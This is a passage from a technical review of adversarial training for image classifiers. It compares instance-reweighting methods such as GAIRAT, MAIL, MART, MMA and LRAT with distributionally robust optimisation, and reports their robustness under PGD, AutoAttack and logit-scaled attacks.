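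A spammer can write any message that carries the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that does the intended damage. Someone who wants to post objectionable pictures on a social network can start from any such picture. Other goals require a specific input. A pirate who streams a boxing match has to show that match, and someone who wants to post a compromising photograph of a person needs a picture of that person. An attacker can often alter these inputs heavily but can't swap them for easier ones.

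An attacker can choose easy inputs without access to the model's parameters. Zeng and colleagues call white-box access to the margins the key prerequisite for a non-uniform attack, but Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* how to mount one without it. They attacked the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues as a black box, with 1,000 candidate images. They first attacked three ordinary networks of their own and ranked the images by how many of these networks each one fooled and how few PGD steps that took. They then submitted the altered images to the target in that order. Finding ten adversarial examples took about 20 queries on average, compared with 101 in random order.

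The savings were larger for the images on which this transfer attack had failed. Suya and colleagues ranked these images by the target's prediction scores, which they already had from the first round of queries. When a query-based attack tried the images in that order, it needed 1,248 queries to find ten more adversarial examples, compared with 26,336 in random order. This supports the premise that vulnerable inputs are easy to identify, even on a network trained to be robust.

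Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that standard robust accuracy takes the worst case over perturbations but only the average over starting images. That average hardly matters if attackers can also reuse an input. He considers a classifier that gets 2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrong. An attacker who submits unaltered test images will find a misclassified one after about 50 attempts. Repeating that image for the rest of 10,000 submissions gives an error rate of 99.51%. Keeping this rate to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000.

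Reweighting the training loss can't solve this problem, because an attacker can exploit any fixed classifier once one of its mistakes is known. Goodfellow suggests using models that keep changing after deployment. Adversarial training can even help this attacker slightly, since it often increases natural error. The TRADES network that Zeng and colleagues tested misclassifies 17% of unaltered images, more than a third as many as it misclassifies under attack. An attacker who favours negative margins will therefore often pick images that need no perturbation.

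Whether the attacker can reuse an input depends on the setting. Goodfellow gives the example of a face recognition system at a guarded entrance. If intruders have to test disguises at the door, each failure risks arrest, so a low average success rate deters them. But if they can buy the same system and test it in private, they can look for a recruit whose face gets past it. A detector of fake images is more exposed, because people can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and spread the one that passes.

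Zeng and colleagues' attacker falls between these cases, favouring vulnerable inputs but also using others. At c = 2, no image can be more than 55 times as likely to be used as another. A real attacker might behave this way if they know little about the model or need variety, but a single value of c can't represent all these situations.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is an older way to prepare for a change in the mixture of inputs. Instead of choosing the weights by a formula, it asks for the worst weights within some limit. Sow and colleagues use a version that trains against

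max over w of [ Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ − r Σᵢ wᵢ log(N · wᵢ) ]

N is the number of training examples, and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The second term penalizes the attacker for moving away from equal weights, and r sets the strength of the penalty. A very large r gives the ordinary average, while r = 0 puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss. For values of r in between, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(Lᵢ / r).

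This weight resembles exp(−c · M), but it depends on the loss, which has no upper limit. At r = 1 and after the same attack, the clear, faint and misclassified cats have weights of 1.01, 2.8 and 404 before rescaling. The misclassified cat counts 143 times as much as the faint one, compared with 4 times under the margin weight at c = 2. A larger r would reduce the difference.

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for not using DRO. They argue that an attacker's choice of inputs may have no limit, although their own weights impose one for any fixed c. They also object that DRO needs the loss of every training example before each update, but this requirement is avoidable. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) estimates the required gradient by drawing hard examples more often, and Sow and colleagues keep a running average across batches.

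#### Does a worst-case mixture favour a different model?

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem that gives a reason to doubt that misjudged risk calls for a different training objective. The theorem covers attackers who reweight the data within a limit on an f-divergence, a family of distances between distributions that includes the KL divergence. If the loss is 1 for every mistake and 0 for every correct prediction, then whichever of two models has the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, as long as the attacker can't push the error to 100%.

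If an attacker can at most double the frequency of any input, a model with 10% error has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 20% error has a worst case of 40%. The worst case depends only on how many mistakes the model makes. The same is true if we count mistakes under attack, so uniform robust accuracy would rank models correctly against this kind of attacker. Zeng and colleagues' measure can rank them differently only because it also depends on the model's confidence.

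Training uses cross-entropy instead of a count of mistakes, so reweighting can still change the model. Hu and colleagues show that for models with a single output score, a solution of the reweighted problem is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. In logistic regression with r = 1, for example, exp(L) equals 1 + exp(−M), with M in logits, so DRO is equivalent to training with an exponential loss. This loss gives more weight to badly misclassified examples, including outliers. Hu and colleagues warn that this can do more harm than good in classification.

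Zeng and colleagues also tested their method against DRO's attacker, which chooses the worst-case weights within a limited distance of equal weights. Training with c = 2 gave a lower weighted loss than the unweighted baseline at every limit they tried. This result has the same weakness as sampled accuracy, because the lower loss may again reflect less confidence in mistakes rather than fewer mistakes.

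Accuracy on the weakest classes is a cleaner test because it counts correct predictions regardless of confidence. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) describes worst-class accuracy as an extreme reweighting, with all the weight on one class. Sow and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD on the most vulnerable 30% of CIFAR-10 classes and found 28.35% for all-adversarial training, 31.24% for Zeng and colleagues' method and 40.13% for one version of their own DRO method. Reweighting can therefore help vulnerable inputs under PGD, although Zeng and colleagues' method had lower overall accuracy than all-adversarial training under AutoAttack.

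#### Moving inputs instead of reweighting them

Another form of DRO lets the attacker move the inputs but penalizes how far they move, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. The attacker can move some inputs farther than others, whereas the usual mixed loss gives every input the same limit, ε. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) proves that attacking each example separately wastes some movement unless the attacker is severely restricted, because the same set of altered inputs could be produced with less movement by matching them to different originals.

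Reweighting and mixing are compatible, since the weights can go inside the adversarial part of the mixed loss:

(1 − a) · (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + a · Σᵢ wᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) use a similar combination for language models in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. They apply DRO weights to the adversarial loss and add the loss on ordinary requests without reweighting it.

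## How do schemes that favour examples near the decision boundary set their weights?

Most of these schemes multiply each image's adversarial loss by a weight that is larger for images that are easier to attack. Some measure ease of attack by counting attack steps, while others use the margin, the loss or the change in the model's prediction. Several published rules give images far from the boundary so little weight that they barely affect training, and adding the natural loss is one way to preserve their influence.

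The common form is

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), with wᵢ ≥ 0 and an average weight of 1

PGD usually finds δᵢ by maximising the unweighted loss, so the weight affects only the parameter update, unlike in the method of Zeng and colleagues. If every weight is 1, the formula gives all-adversarial training. Because the average weight is fixed, an image can gain weight only if others lose it. In practice, training rescales the weights within each batch, so an image's final weight also depends on the other images in its batch.

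### The capacity argument

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced the GAIRAT method and gave the usual argument for unequal weights, that networks are too small to fit every adversarial example. A ResNet-18 trained on the natural loss easily fits all the CIFAR-10 training images. When trained only on adversarial examples at ε = 8/255, neither this network nor larger ones came close to zero error on the attacked training images within 100 epochs, and adding many parameters reduced the error only modestly. At ε = 16/255, networks had difficulty fitting even the unaltered training images. By this argument, a network should use its limited capacity on images near the boundary, because those determine where the boundary goes.

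This evidence is suggestive, but 100 epochs may be too few. The paper's explanation for the shortage is also imprecise. All-adversarial training has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each image, and the paper gives the neighbourhood's size as (1 + ε)^d for d input values, which grows exponentially with d. But the permitted region is a cube with volume (2ε)^d, which shrinks as d grows if ε is below 0.5. The cube does have exponentially many corners, 2^d, and attacks that follow the sign of the gradient often end at one.

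A second argument is about the later stages of training, when the network resists attacks on more and more of its training images. If all images count equally, these "guarded" images dominate the average, and the few that are still "attackable" have little influence. The paper argues that this causes robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines while robustness on the training images keeps improving. The two arguments need separate evidence, since a lack of capacity would normally cause underfitting rather than overfitting.

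Cross-entropy already gives larger gradients to hard examples, so it isn't obvious why training needs extra weights. The paper explains the need by a "blocking effect". A network trained against attacks that maximise the loss learns to prevent high losses, so the size of the loss becomes a weaker guide to which images are important. Suppose a robust network gives the true class a probability of 0.7 on one attacked image and 0.4 on another. The gradients on the true class's logit have sizes 0.3 and 0.6, a ratio of only two, whereas the faint cat's gradient was 79 times the clear cat's.

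### GAIRAT: counting attack steps

GAIRAT measures closeness by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify an image. An image that the network gets wrong without an attack has a count of 0, and one that withstands all K steps has a count of K. PGD always runs for the full K steps, and the network trains on the final perturbation, so the count requires almost no extra computation. The weight is

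w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. The constant λ shifts the curve, and a very large λ makes all the weights equal. With K = 10 and the usual λ = −1, the formula simplifies to

w = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ − 8))

The weight is one half at four steps. Well beyond that point, each further step divides it by about 7.4.

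The paper calls the best weighting function an open question and also tries two gentler functions. One replaces the expression with a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the same curve at half the steepness. The other is a straight line, 1 − κ/(K + 1). The table gives the weights before rescaling.

| Steps needed, κ | tanh | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
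| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

If a batch consists of four images with these counts, rescaling roughly doubles the tanh weights, to 2.00, 1.76, 0.24 and 0.00001. The last image, which withstands the attack, has almost no influence on the update. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2 in a network trained with GAIRAT.

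The count is a crude measure of distance. The paper approximates the distance to the boundary as κ times the step size, but this can't hold for high counts. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, four steps in the same direction reach the edge of the budget. A count of eight therefore means that the attack had to change direction, not that the boundary is twice as far away as it is for an image with a count of four. The printed algorithm also doesn't check the prediction after the last step, so a count of ten covers both images that the model misclassifies only after the tenth step and images that it classifies correctly throughout.

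GAIRAT always gives the largest weight to images that the network already misclassifies. The paper notes that one could discard images far on the wrong side of the decision boundary as outliers, but GAIRAT keeps them. A mislabelled image would therefore count as much as a useful one near the boundary.

#### Starting with equal weights

Early in training, the boundary is still in the wrong place, so an image's distance from it is a poor guide to how much that image matters. GAIRAT therefore starts with a "burn-in period" in which every weight is 1, lasting for the first 30 of 100 epochs in its main CIFAR-10 experiment. Later methods use a similar delay, often of about 75 epochs, because misleading early weights could train the network badly and so produce more misleading weights.

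Reweighting typically starts around the time the learning rate first drops, after a burn-in period of ordinary all-adversarial training. It therefore mostly affects the later, finer adjustments to the network. The longer the burn-in, the more closely the whole procedure resembles all-adversarial training.

### MAIL: using the probability margin

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, object that GAIRAT's count takes only a few values and depends on the attack's path. In one of their examples, ordinary PGD stalled after 14 steps and had not fooled the network after 50, while a version with momentum and adjustable step sizes succeeded at step 15. GAIRAT would have treated the image as safe because its attack got stuck. They also found images with the maximum count whose margins placed them close to the boundary.

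Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), uses the margin M in probabilities. The weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(s · (M − m)))

where s sets the steepness and m is the margin at which the weight is one half. Wang, Liu and colleagues use s = 10 and m = −0.5 with all-adversarial training, and the gentler s = 2 and m = 0 with TRADES. They prefer probabilities to logits because logits can have different scales for different classes.

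The table applies GAIRAT and MAIL to the three cats from earlier. The attack has a budget of 0.1 and takes ten steps of 0.02. The faint cat is 0.05 from the boundary, so the third step fools the classifier.

| | Clear cat | Faint cat | Misclassified cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD steps counted | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| GAIRAT weight | 0.000006 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Margin after the attack | 0.98 | −0.29 | −0.995 |
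| MAIL weight, s = 10, m = −0.5 | 0.0000004 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MAIL weight, s = 2, m = 0 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

With the steeper setting, MAIL mainly favours images that the attack pushes well past the boundary, although such methods are usually described as favouring images near it. An adversarial example exactly on the boundary has a weight of only 0.007, compared with 0.99 for the confidently misclassified cat.

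Wang, Liu and colleagues consider three ways to measure the margin. The first uses the unaltered image, and the second, their default, uses the attacked one. The third measures how far the true class's probability has dropped when the attack first succeeds, since they reason that a safer image starts from a higher probability. They largely set the third aside because it has a different range and means something similar to the margin on the unaltered image.

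More seriously, the rule would favour images that the attack barely affects, because their probability drops only slightly. The clear cat's probability falls by 0.006 over all ten steps, and the faint cat's falls by 0.18 by the time it is misclassified, so the clear cat would get the larger weight.

Using the margin removes the need for a step count, but the weights still depend partly on the attack. The default version uses the perturbation that PGD finds, so a vulnerable image can look safe if the attack gets stuck.

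### MART: treating mistakes differently

By definition, an image that the network already misclassifies has no adversarial examples. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether training should treat such images differently. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, changing how the training handled one group or the other.

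Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced robustness, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed had little effect. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference. Penalising changes in the prediction improved robustness when applied to either group, but more so for the misclassified images. These results were a reason to change the loss on the misclassified images rather than the attack.

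The resulting method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), uses the loss

BCE(x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

λ is 5 or 6 in most of their experiments. BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which adds a term for the strongest wrong class:

BCE(x′, y) = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′))

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.4. Cross-entropy is then 0.92, regardless of how the other 0.6 is divided among the wrong classes. The boosted loss adds a term that is 0.36 if two wrong classes have 0.3 each, and 0.92 if one wrong class has all 0.6. With only two classes, the boosted loss is always twice the cross-entropy.

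The KL term comes from TRADES. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives it more weight when the network assigns the true class a low probability on the unaltered image. This factor is a continuous version of a yes-or-no test of whether the network misclassifies the image. It is 0.002 for the clear cat, 0.35 for the faint cat and 0.99 for the misclassified cat.

But the KL divergence is small when the network is confidently wrong. At λ = 6, the complete second term is 0.00004 for the clear cat, 0.37 for the faint cat and 0.02 for the misclassified cat. It is therefore largest for the faint cat, which the network is uncertain about, even though the method is named for misclassified examples. The misclassified cat affects training mainly through its boosted cross-entropy, which is not multiplied by a weight.

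MART has no separate natural loss. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is the only part of the formula that depends on both the label and the prediction on the unaltered image. Training can reduce this factor by raising p_y(x), which pushes the network somewhat towards classifying unaltered images correctly.

Whereas some schemes give misclassified images more influence, *A3T* (2022) reduces their effect on the boundary by perturbing them in a way that lowers their loss. It attributes these mistakes to images of other classes that lie so close that the network cannot fit both.

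### MMA: a separate budget for each image

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, vary the size of the perturbation instead of the weight. They argue that some images are naturally more ambiguous than others, so a single ε will be too large for some and too small for others. Their max-margin adversarial (MMA) method uses the distance dᵢ from image i to the boundary, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. The objective is

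Σ over correct images of max(0, d_max − dᵢ) + β · Σ over misclassified images of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The first sum pushes the boundary away from each correctly classified image until the distance reaches d_max. The second is the natural loss on images the network misclassifies, and β sets the balance between the two.

Maximising dᵢ directly is hard because changing the parameters also changes the shortest perturbation. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering a logit-based loss at the end of that perturbation increases the distance, if the parameter step is a suitable size. Training therefore searches for the point where the image crosses the boundary, then reduces the loss there. In practice, it uses cross-entropy instead of the logit-based loss because cross-entropy has more stable gradients.

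The faint cat therefore gets a perturbation of 0.05 instead of the full 0.1. The clear cat is 0.5 from the boundary, so with d_max = 0.15 it contributes nothing. MMA sets no explicit weights, but it can still drop distant images, and GAIRAT comes close to doing the same.

Ding and colleagues also use this approach to explain the effect of a fixed budget ε. If ε is smaller than an image's distance to the boundary, training only on adversarial examples increases a lower bound on that distance. If ε is larger, it increases an upper bound, which need not increase the distance.

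MMA sets the adversarial share to 0 for each misclassified image and to 1 for each correctly classified image within d_max. Wang, Zou and colleagues found that leaving misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced robustness. However, their experiment used a fixed group of images, while MMA starts perturbing an image as soon as the network classifies it correctly.

### Keeping distant images with the natural loss

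Applying the weights only to the adversarial part of the mixed loss keeps images far from the decision boundary from losing all their influence on training. Suppose a = 0.5 and the four images from the GAIRAT example have rescaled weights w of 2.00, 1.76, 0.24 and 0.00001. Each image's total weight is 0.5 + 0.5w, which gives 1.50, 1.38, 0.62 and 0.50. The image that withstands the attack now has a third of the weight of the most vulnerable one, but almost all of that weight is on its natural loss, so it still contributes almost nothing to training the network to resist attacks.

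#### LRAT: returning unused weight

Gao and colleagues want to keep every image because an image that is safe from one attack may be vulnerable to another. They compared PGD with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which raises the highest wrong logit relative to the true one. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images most vulnerable to PGD differed from the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW. Weights based on PGD alone could therefore remove images the network needs to resist CW.

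Their method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image in several ways and gives each result j its own weight. The loss for image i is

[C − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ]₊ · L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · L(θ, xᵢⱼ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the image after attack j, and [·]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. The constant C is the minimum total weight of an image. If the adversarial weights add up to less than C, the natural loss gets the difference. For example, if C = 1 and the only adversarial weight is 0.3, the natural loss gets a weight of 0.7 and the image's adversarial share is 0.3. If the adversarial weight is 1.4 instead, the natural loss gets zero weight and the share is 1.

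The weights are w = 2 · √(1 − V), where V is the probability of the true class for a PGD example and the margin in probabilities for a CW example. The square root makes this "local" reweighting much gentler than GAIRAT's, but it still gives some images much more weight than others. With both attacks, the total weight is 0.44 for the clear cat and 3.88 for the faint cat, about nine times as much.

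Gao and colleagues set C to 0.1, which leaves the natural loss almost unused. Before rescaling, an image's adversarial weights fall below 0.1 only if the network gives the true class more than 99.9% probability even after the attacks, and the natural loss on such an image is usually tiny. In their experiments, they also applied the unused weight to the sum of the natural loss and the PGD loss, rather than to the natural loss alone. They suggest using the natural loss when accuracy on ordinary images matters, and the adversarial loss when unknown attacks are the main concern.

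#### Adding weights to TRADES

TRADES already includes the natural loss, but researchers disagree about which of its two terms to reweight. MAIL's version weights the KL term and leaves the natural loss alone:

Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + β · Σᵢ wᵢ · KLᵢ

Every image then keeps its full natural loss, however far it is from the boundary.

GAIRAT's version instead weights the natural loss and leaves the KL term unweighted. The paper explains that the TRADES attack does not use the label, so the label enters only through the unaltered image. As a result, an image that withstands all ten attack steps has a natural-loss weight close to zero but keeps its full KL term. Training still encourages a stable prediction for that image but does little to make the prediction correct.

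### Weights based on the loss or the change in prediction

Sow and colleagues criticise GAIRAT and MAIL for choosing their weighting functions by intuition. Their doubly robust method instead uses the worst-case weights from DRO, which are proportional to exp(Lᵢ/r). Substituting these weights into the objective gives a formula without separate weights:

r · log[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(Lᵢ/r) ]

For the three cats at r = 1, this gives 4.91, which is higher than the average adversarial loss of 2.35 because the misclassified cat's term makes up most of the sum. DRO's penalty on unequal weights determines the form of the weights, but someone still has to choose r.

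The method also accounts for how each perturbation changes with the parameters, instead of treating it as fixed during the parameter update. Sow and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the perturbation strictly inside the budget so that it changes smoothly, and they include this change when they calculate the gradient.

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, combine two measures of vulnerability. One is the network's confidence in the true class before the attack, and the other is how much the attack changes the prediction. The weight is

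w = α · exp(−γ · p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) + β

The constant β is a minimum weight, so every image still counts in training. Here the KL divergence is used only to compute the weight, whereas in TRADES and MART it is part of the loss that training reduces.

With all-adversarial training, Fakorede and colleagues use α = 7, γ = 10 and β = 0.007. This gives the clear cat a weight of 0.007, the faint cat 0.009 and the misclassified cat 0.033. The misclassified cat has less than five times the clear cat's weight, partly because the attack barely changes the model's prediction for it. The minimum weight, β, makes up most of the faint cat's weight.

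The printed algorithm doesn't rescale these weights to an average of 1. Every image has a weight of 1 until epoch 76, when switching to these weights would shrink the weighted loss for these three cats at least thirtyfold. Some of the method's effect could therefore come from smaller updates, as with the unscaled weights of Zeng and colleagues.

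## Does giving more weight to examples near the boundary make models more robust?

Giving more weight to images near the boundary usually raises accuracy under PGD but often lowers it under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT gains six or seven points over all-adversarial training in its own PGD tests and loses between four and fifteen points in AutoAttack tests. Less extreme weights avoid most of this drop. The gains that remain under AutoAttack come mainly from adding weights to TRADES or from changing the loss function for hard images.

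### An attack that scales the logits

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* compares GAIRAT with all-adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-32-10 and a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031. At the end of training, GAIRAT had 53.76% robust accuracy and all-adversarial training had 46.73%, a gap of 7.0 points. At their best checkpoints, earlier in training, they had 57.81% and 51.96%, a gap of 5.9 points. GAIRAT's natural accuracy was about one point lower.

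Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT and changed one detail of the PGD attack, multiplying the logits by a constant before the softmax whenever it computed a gradient. This doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so predictions stay the same, but it can change the direction of PGD's steps. In the table, "long PGD" means 40 steps from each of five random starts.

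| Training | 20-step PGD | The same, logits × 10 | Long PGD | The same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-adversarial | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Hitaj and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0.01 to 100. The all-adversarial network was weakest without scaling, and GAIRAT was weakest at a factor of 10. If we judge each network by the most damaging attack in the table, GAIRAT is about three points less robust than the baseline. The unscaled scores come from the earlier papers, so the size of each change is approximate.

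The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why scaling helps the attacker:

∇ₓL = Σ over k ≠ y of p_k · (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y)

Each wrong class pulls the perturbation in its own direction, with a strength equal to its probability. Suppose there are ten classes, the true class has a logit of 1, its closest rival has 0.8 and the other eight have 0. The rival's probability is 0.17, while the other eight have 0.62 between them. Most of the pull is therefore towards classes that PGD has little chance of reaching. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the rival 99.7% of the probability on wrong classes, so PGD moves towards the nearest boundary.

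Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger gradients. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so making every component larger changes nothing unless the computer had rounded some of them to zero. The change in the gradient's direction is a more likely explanation. When a network has larger logits, its gradient already depends mostly on the closest rival class. Scaling the logits further can push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient is rounded to zero, as in the toy classifier whose weights were multiplied by 100. That would explain why the all-adversarial network looked more robust under the scaled attack.

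Running PGD for longer does not expose the problem. The GAIRAT paper increased the number of steps from 10 to 100 and found that the attack had converged, which is normally reassuring. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

The GAIRAT paper reports that GAIRAT's accuracy falls to around 40% under the CW attack, which directly targets the strongest wrong class. It reports a similar fall for all-adversarial training and attributes both to a mismatch between training on PGD and testing on CW. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues, who developed MAIL, tested a ResNet-18, GAIRAT scored 39.86% under CW and all-adversarial training scored 51.61%. Both networks had trained on PGD examples, so the mismatch can't explain the difference.

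### Smaller margins on easy images

In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) tested several of these schemes against PGD and each component of AutoAttack. Almost all of them were more accurate than all-adversarial training under PGD and its self-tuning version, but most were less accurate under the most damaging attack. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. SOVR is Kanai and colleagues' own method, and EWAT gives more weight to images whose predictions are more uncertain.

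| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-adversarial | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| GAIRAT | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| MMA | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| MART | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| EWAT | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |
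| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% |
| SOVR with TRADES | 49.8% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 24.6% |

MMA's low robustness scores partly reflect a trade-off with natural accuracy, which was 85.5% on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, against 81.6% for all-adversarial training. This trade-off does not explain the low scores of GAIRAT and MAIL, whose natural accuracies of 78.7% and 79.5% were also below the baseline. MART, which does not reweight the adversarial loss itself, comes much closer to the baseline and sometimes beats it.

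To find the cause, Kanai and colleagues plotted the logit margins of the attacked training images. All-adversarial training produced two peaks, one for easy images with large margins and one for hard images with margins near zero. GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA each produced a single sharp peak near zero. They lowered the margins of easy images without raising those of hard ones. This fits how the weights work, since training does little to keep an easy image's margin large when the image has almost no weight.

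Since a small logit margin does not always mean that the boundary is close, Kanai and colleagues also compared the margin with how quickly the logits can change. No permitted perturbation can alter a correct prediction if

margin on the unaltered image ≥ (L_max + L_y) · ε

where L_y is the fastest rate at which the true class's logit can change and L_max is the fastest rate for any class. Doubling all the logits doubles both sides. These rates are hard to compute for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues used the slopes at the image itself. On this estimate, most of the reweighting schemes left more images exposed than all-adversarial training did. The slopes can be steeper elsewhere within the budget, so an image that passes the estimated test may still be vulnerable.

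### A different loss for hard images

Kanai and colleagues argue that increasing an example's weight is an ineffective way to raise its margin. They study a simplified problem in which an image's logits start at zero and training can move them freely. With K classes, a weight of w and a long training time t, cross-entropy produces a margin of roughly log(K · w · t). Multiplying the weight by 10 therefore adds only about 2.3 to the margin, however long training lasts.

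Their alternative is the one-vs-the-rest loss:

log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ over k ≠ y of log(1 + exp(z_k))

The new loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, pushing the true class's logit up and every other logit down. In the simplified problem, the true and wrong logits move in opposite directions at equal speed, and the margin grows like 2 · log(w · t). Under cross-entropy with ten classes, each wrong logit falls only a ninth as fast as the true one rises. After enough training, the new loss gives twice the margin of cross-entropy, regardless of the weights. In actual adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it gave 1.87 times the margin.

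SOVR applies this loss only to the images with the smallest logit margins in each batch and uses ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new loss covers 40% of each batch and has a coefficient of 0.4. For random logits, the new loss is about four times as large as cross-entropy, and the coefficient partly offsets this difference.

SOVR improves robust accuracy over all-adversarial training by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 to 2.9 on SVHN, and keeps natural accuracy within a point of the baseline. It also raised robust accuracy from 59.3% to 60.9% when training included a million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was highest when the new loss was applied to 40% of images. Applying it to every image enlarged the margins further but widened the gap between robustness on training and test images. Treating hard images differently can therefore help, even though weighted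 cross-entropy mostly failed.

### Do better weights fix the problem?

Researchers who proposed later schemes replied that GAIRAT simply measures vulnerability badly. Four groups tested such schemes on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. In the table, "own method" means the method each group proposed for use without TRADES.

| Tested by | All-adversarial | GAIRAT | MAIL | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
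| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 44.90% | 33.35% | 44.22% | MAIL |
| Kanai and colleagues | 48.0% | 37.7% | 39.6% | SOVR, 49.4% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | 47.92% | 32.89% | 44.22% | Vulnerability-aware, 48.21% |
| Sow and colleagues | 45.22% | 41.10% | 44.08% | Doubly robust, 44.20–45.58% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues' method, MAIL, improved greatly on GAIRAT by replacing its step count with the probability margin, but it still did not beat unweighted training. Their all-adversarial baseline scored about three points lower than those of Kanai and of Fakorede and colleagues, which made MAIL look closer to the baseline than it did in Kanai's test. Fakorede and colleagues report the same MAIL score and standard deviation as the original paper, to the second decimal place, so their figure is probably not an independent measurement.

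Results from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, suggest that MAIL also masks its gradients, though far less than GAIRAT does. Fakorede and colleagues ran the attack on WideResNet-34-10 networks. All-adversarial training scored 60.12% under Square Attack and 54.45% under 100-step PGD. GAIRAT scored lower under Square Attack (51.97%) than under PGD (57.09%). MAIL did too, but by a smaller margin (58.34% and 58.86%).

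Fakorede and colleagues also tested the two factors in their own weight separately, using a ResNet-18.

| Factors in the weight | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.58% | 51.75% | 47.92% |
| Confidence | 54.50% | 49.61% | 45.48% |
| Change in prediction | 51.17% | 51.90% | 47.95% |
| Both | 56.42% | 52.18% | 48.21% |

Weighting by confidence alone gains 2.9 points under PGD but loses 2.4 under AutoAttack, the same pattern as GAIRAT. The full weight gains 4.8 points under PGD but only 0.3 under AutoAttack, which is less than the baseline's standard deviation across runs. On a larger network and three other datasets, it stays within 0.4 points of all-adversarial training under AutoAttack. The full weight avoids the harm of earlier weights but does not make the network clearly more robust. Fakorede and colleagues suggest that GAIRAT and MAIL fail because they reduce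 the influence of safer images too much.

Sow and colleagues tested three versions of their doubly robust method. On CIFAR-10, these scored eight to nine points higher than all-adversarial training under PGD, but their AutoAttack scores ranged from one point below the baseline to 0.4 points above it. On SVHN, AutoAttack scores improved from 46.27% for the baseline to 48.32% and 49.13%. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, the method scored up to 0.6 points below the baseline. The method also accounts for how each perturbation changes with the network's parameters, so example weighting may not explain all of the gain on SVHN.

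In the same comparison, Zeng and colleagues' method matched all-adversarial training under PGD but scored 4.3 points below it under AutoAttack, at 40.9%.

### Adding weights to TRADES

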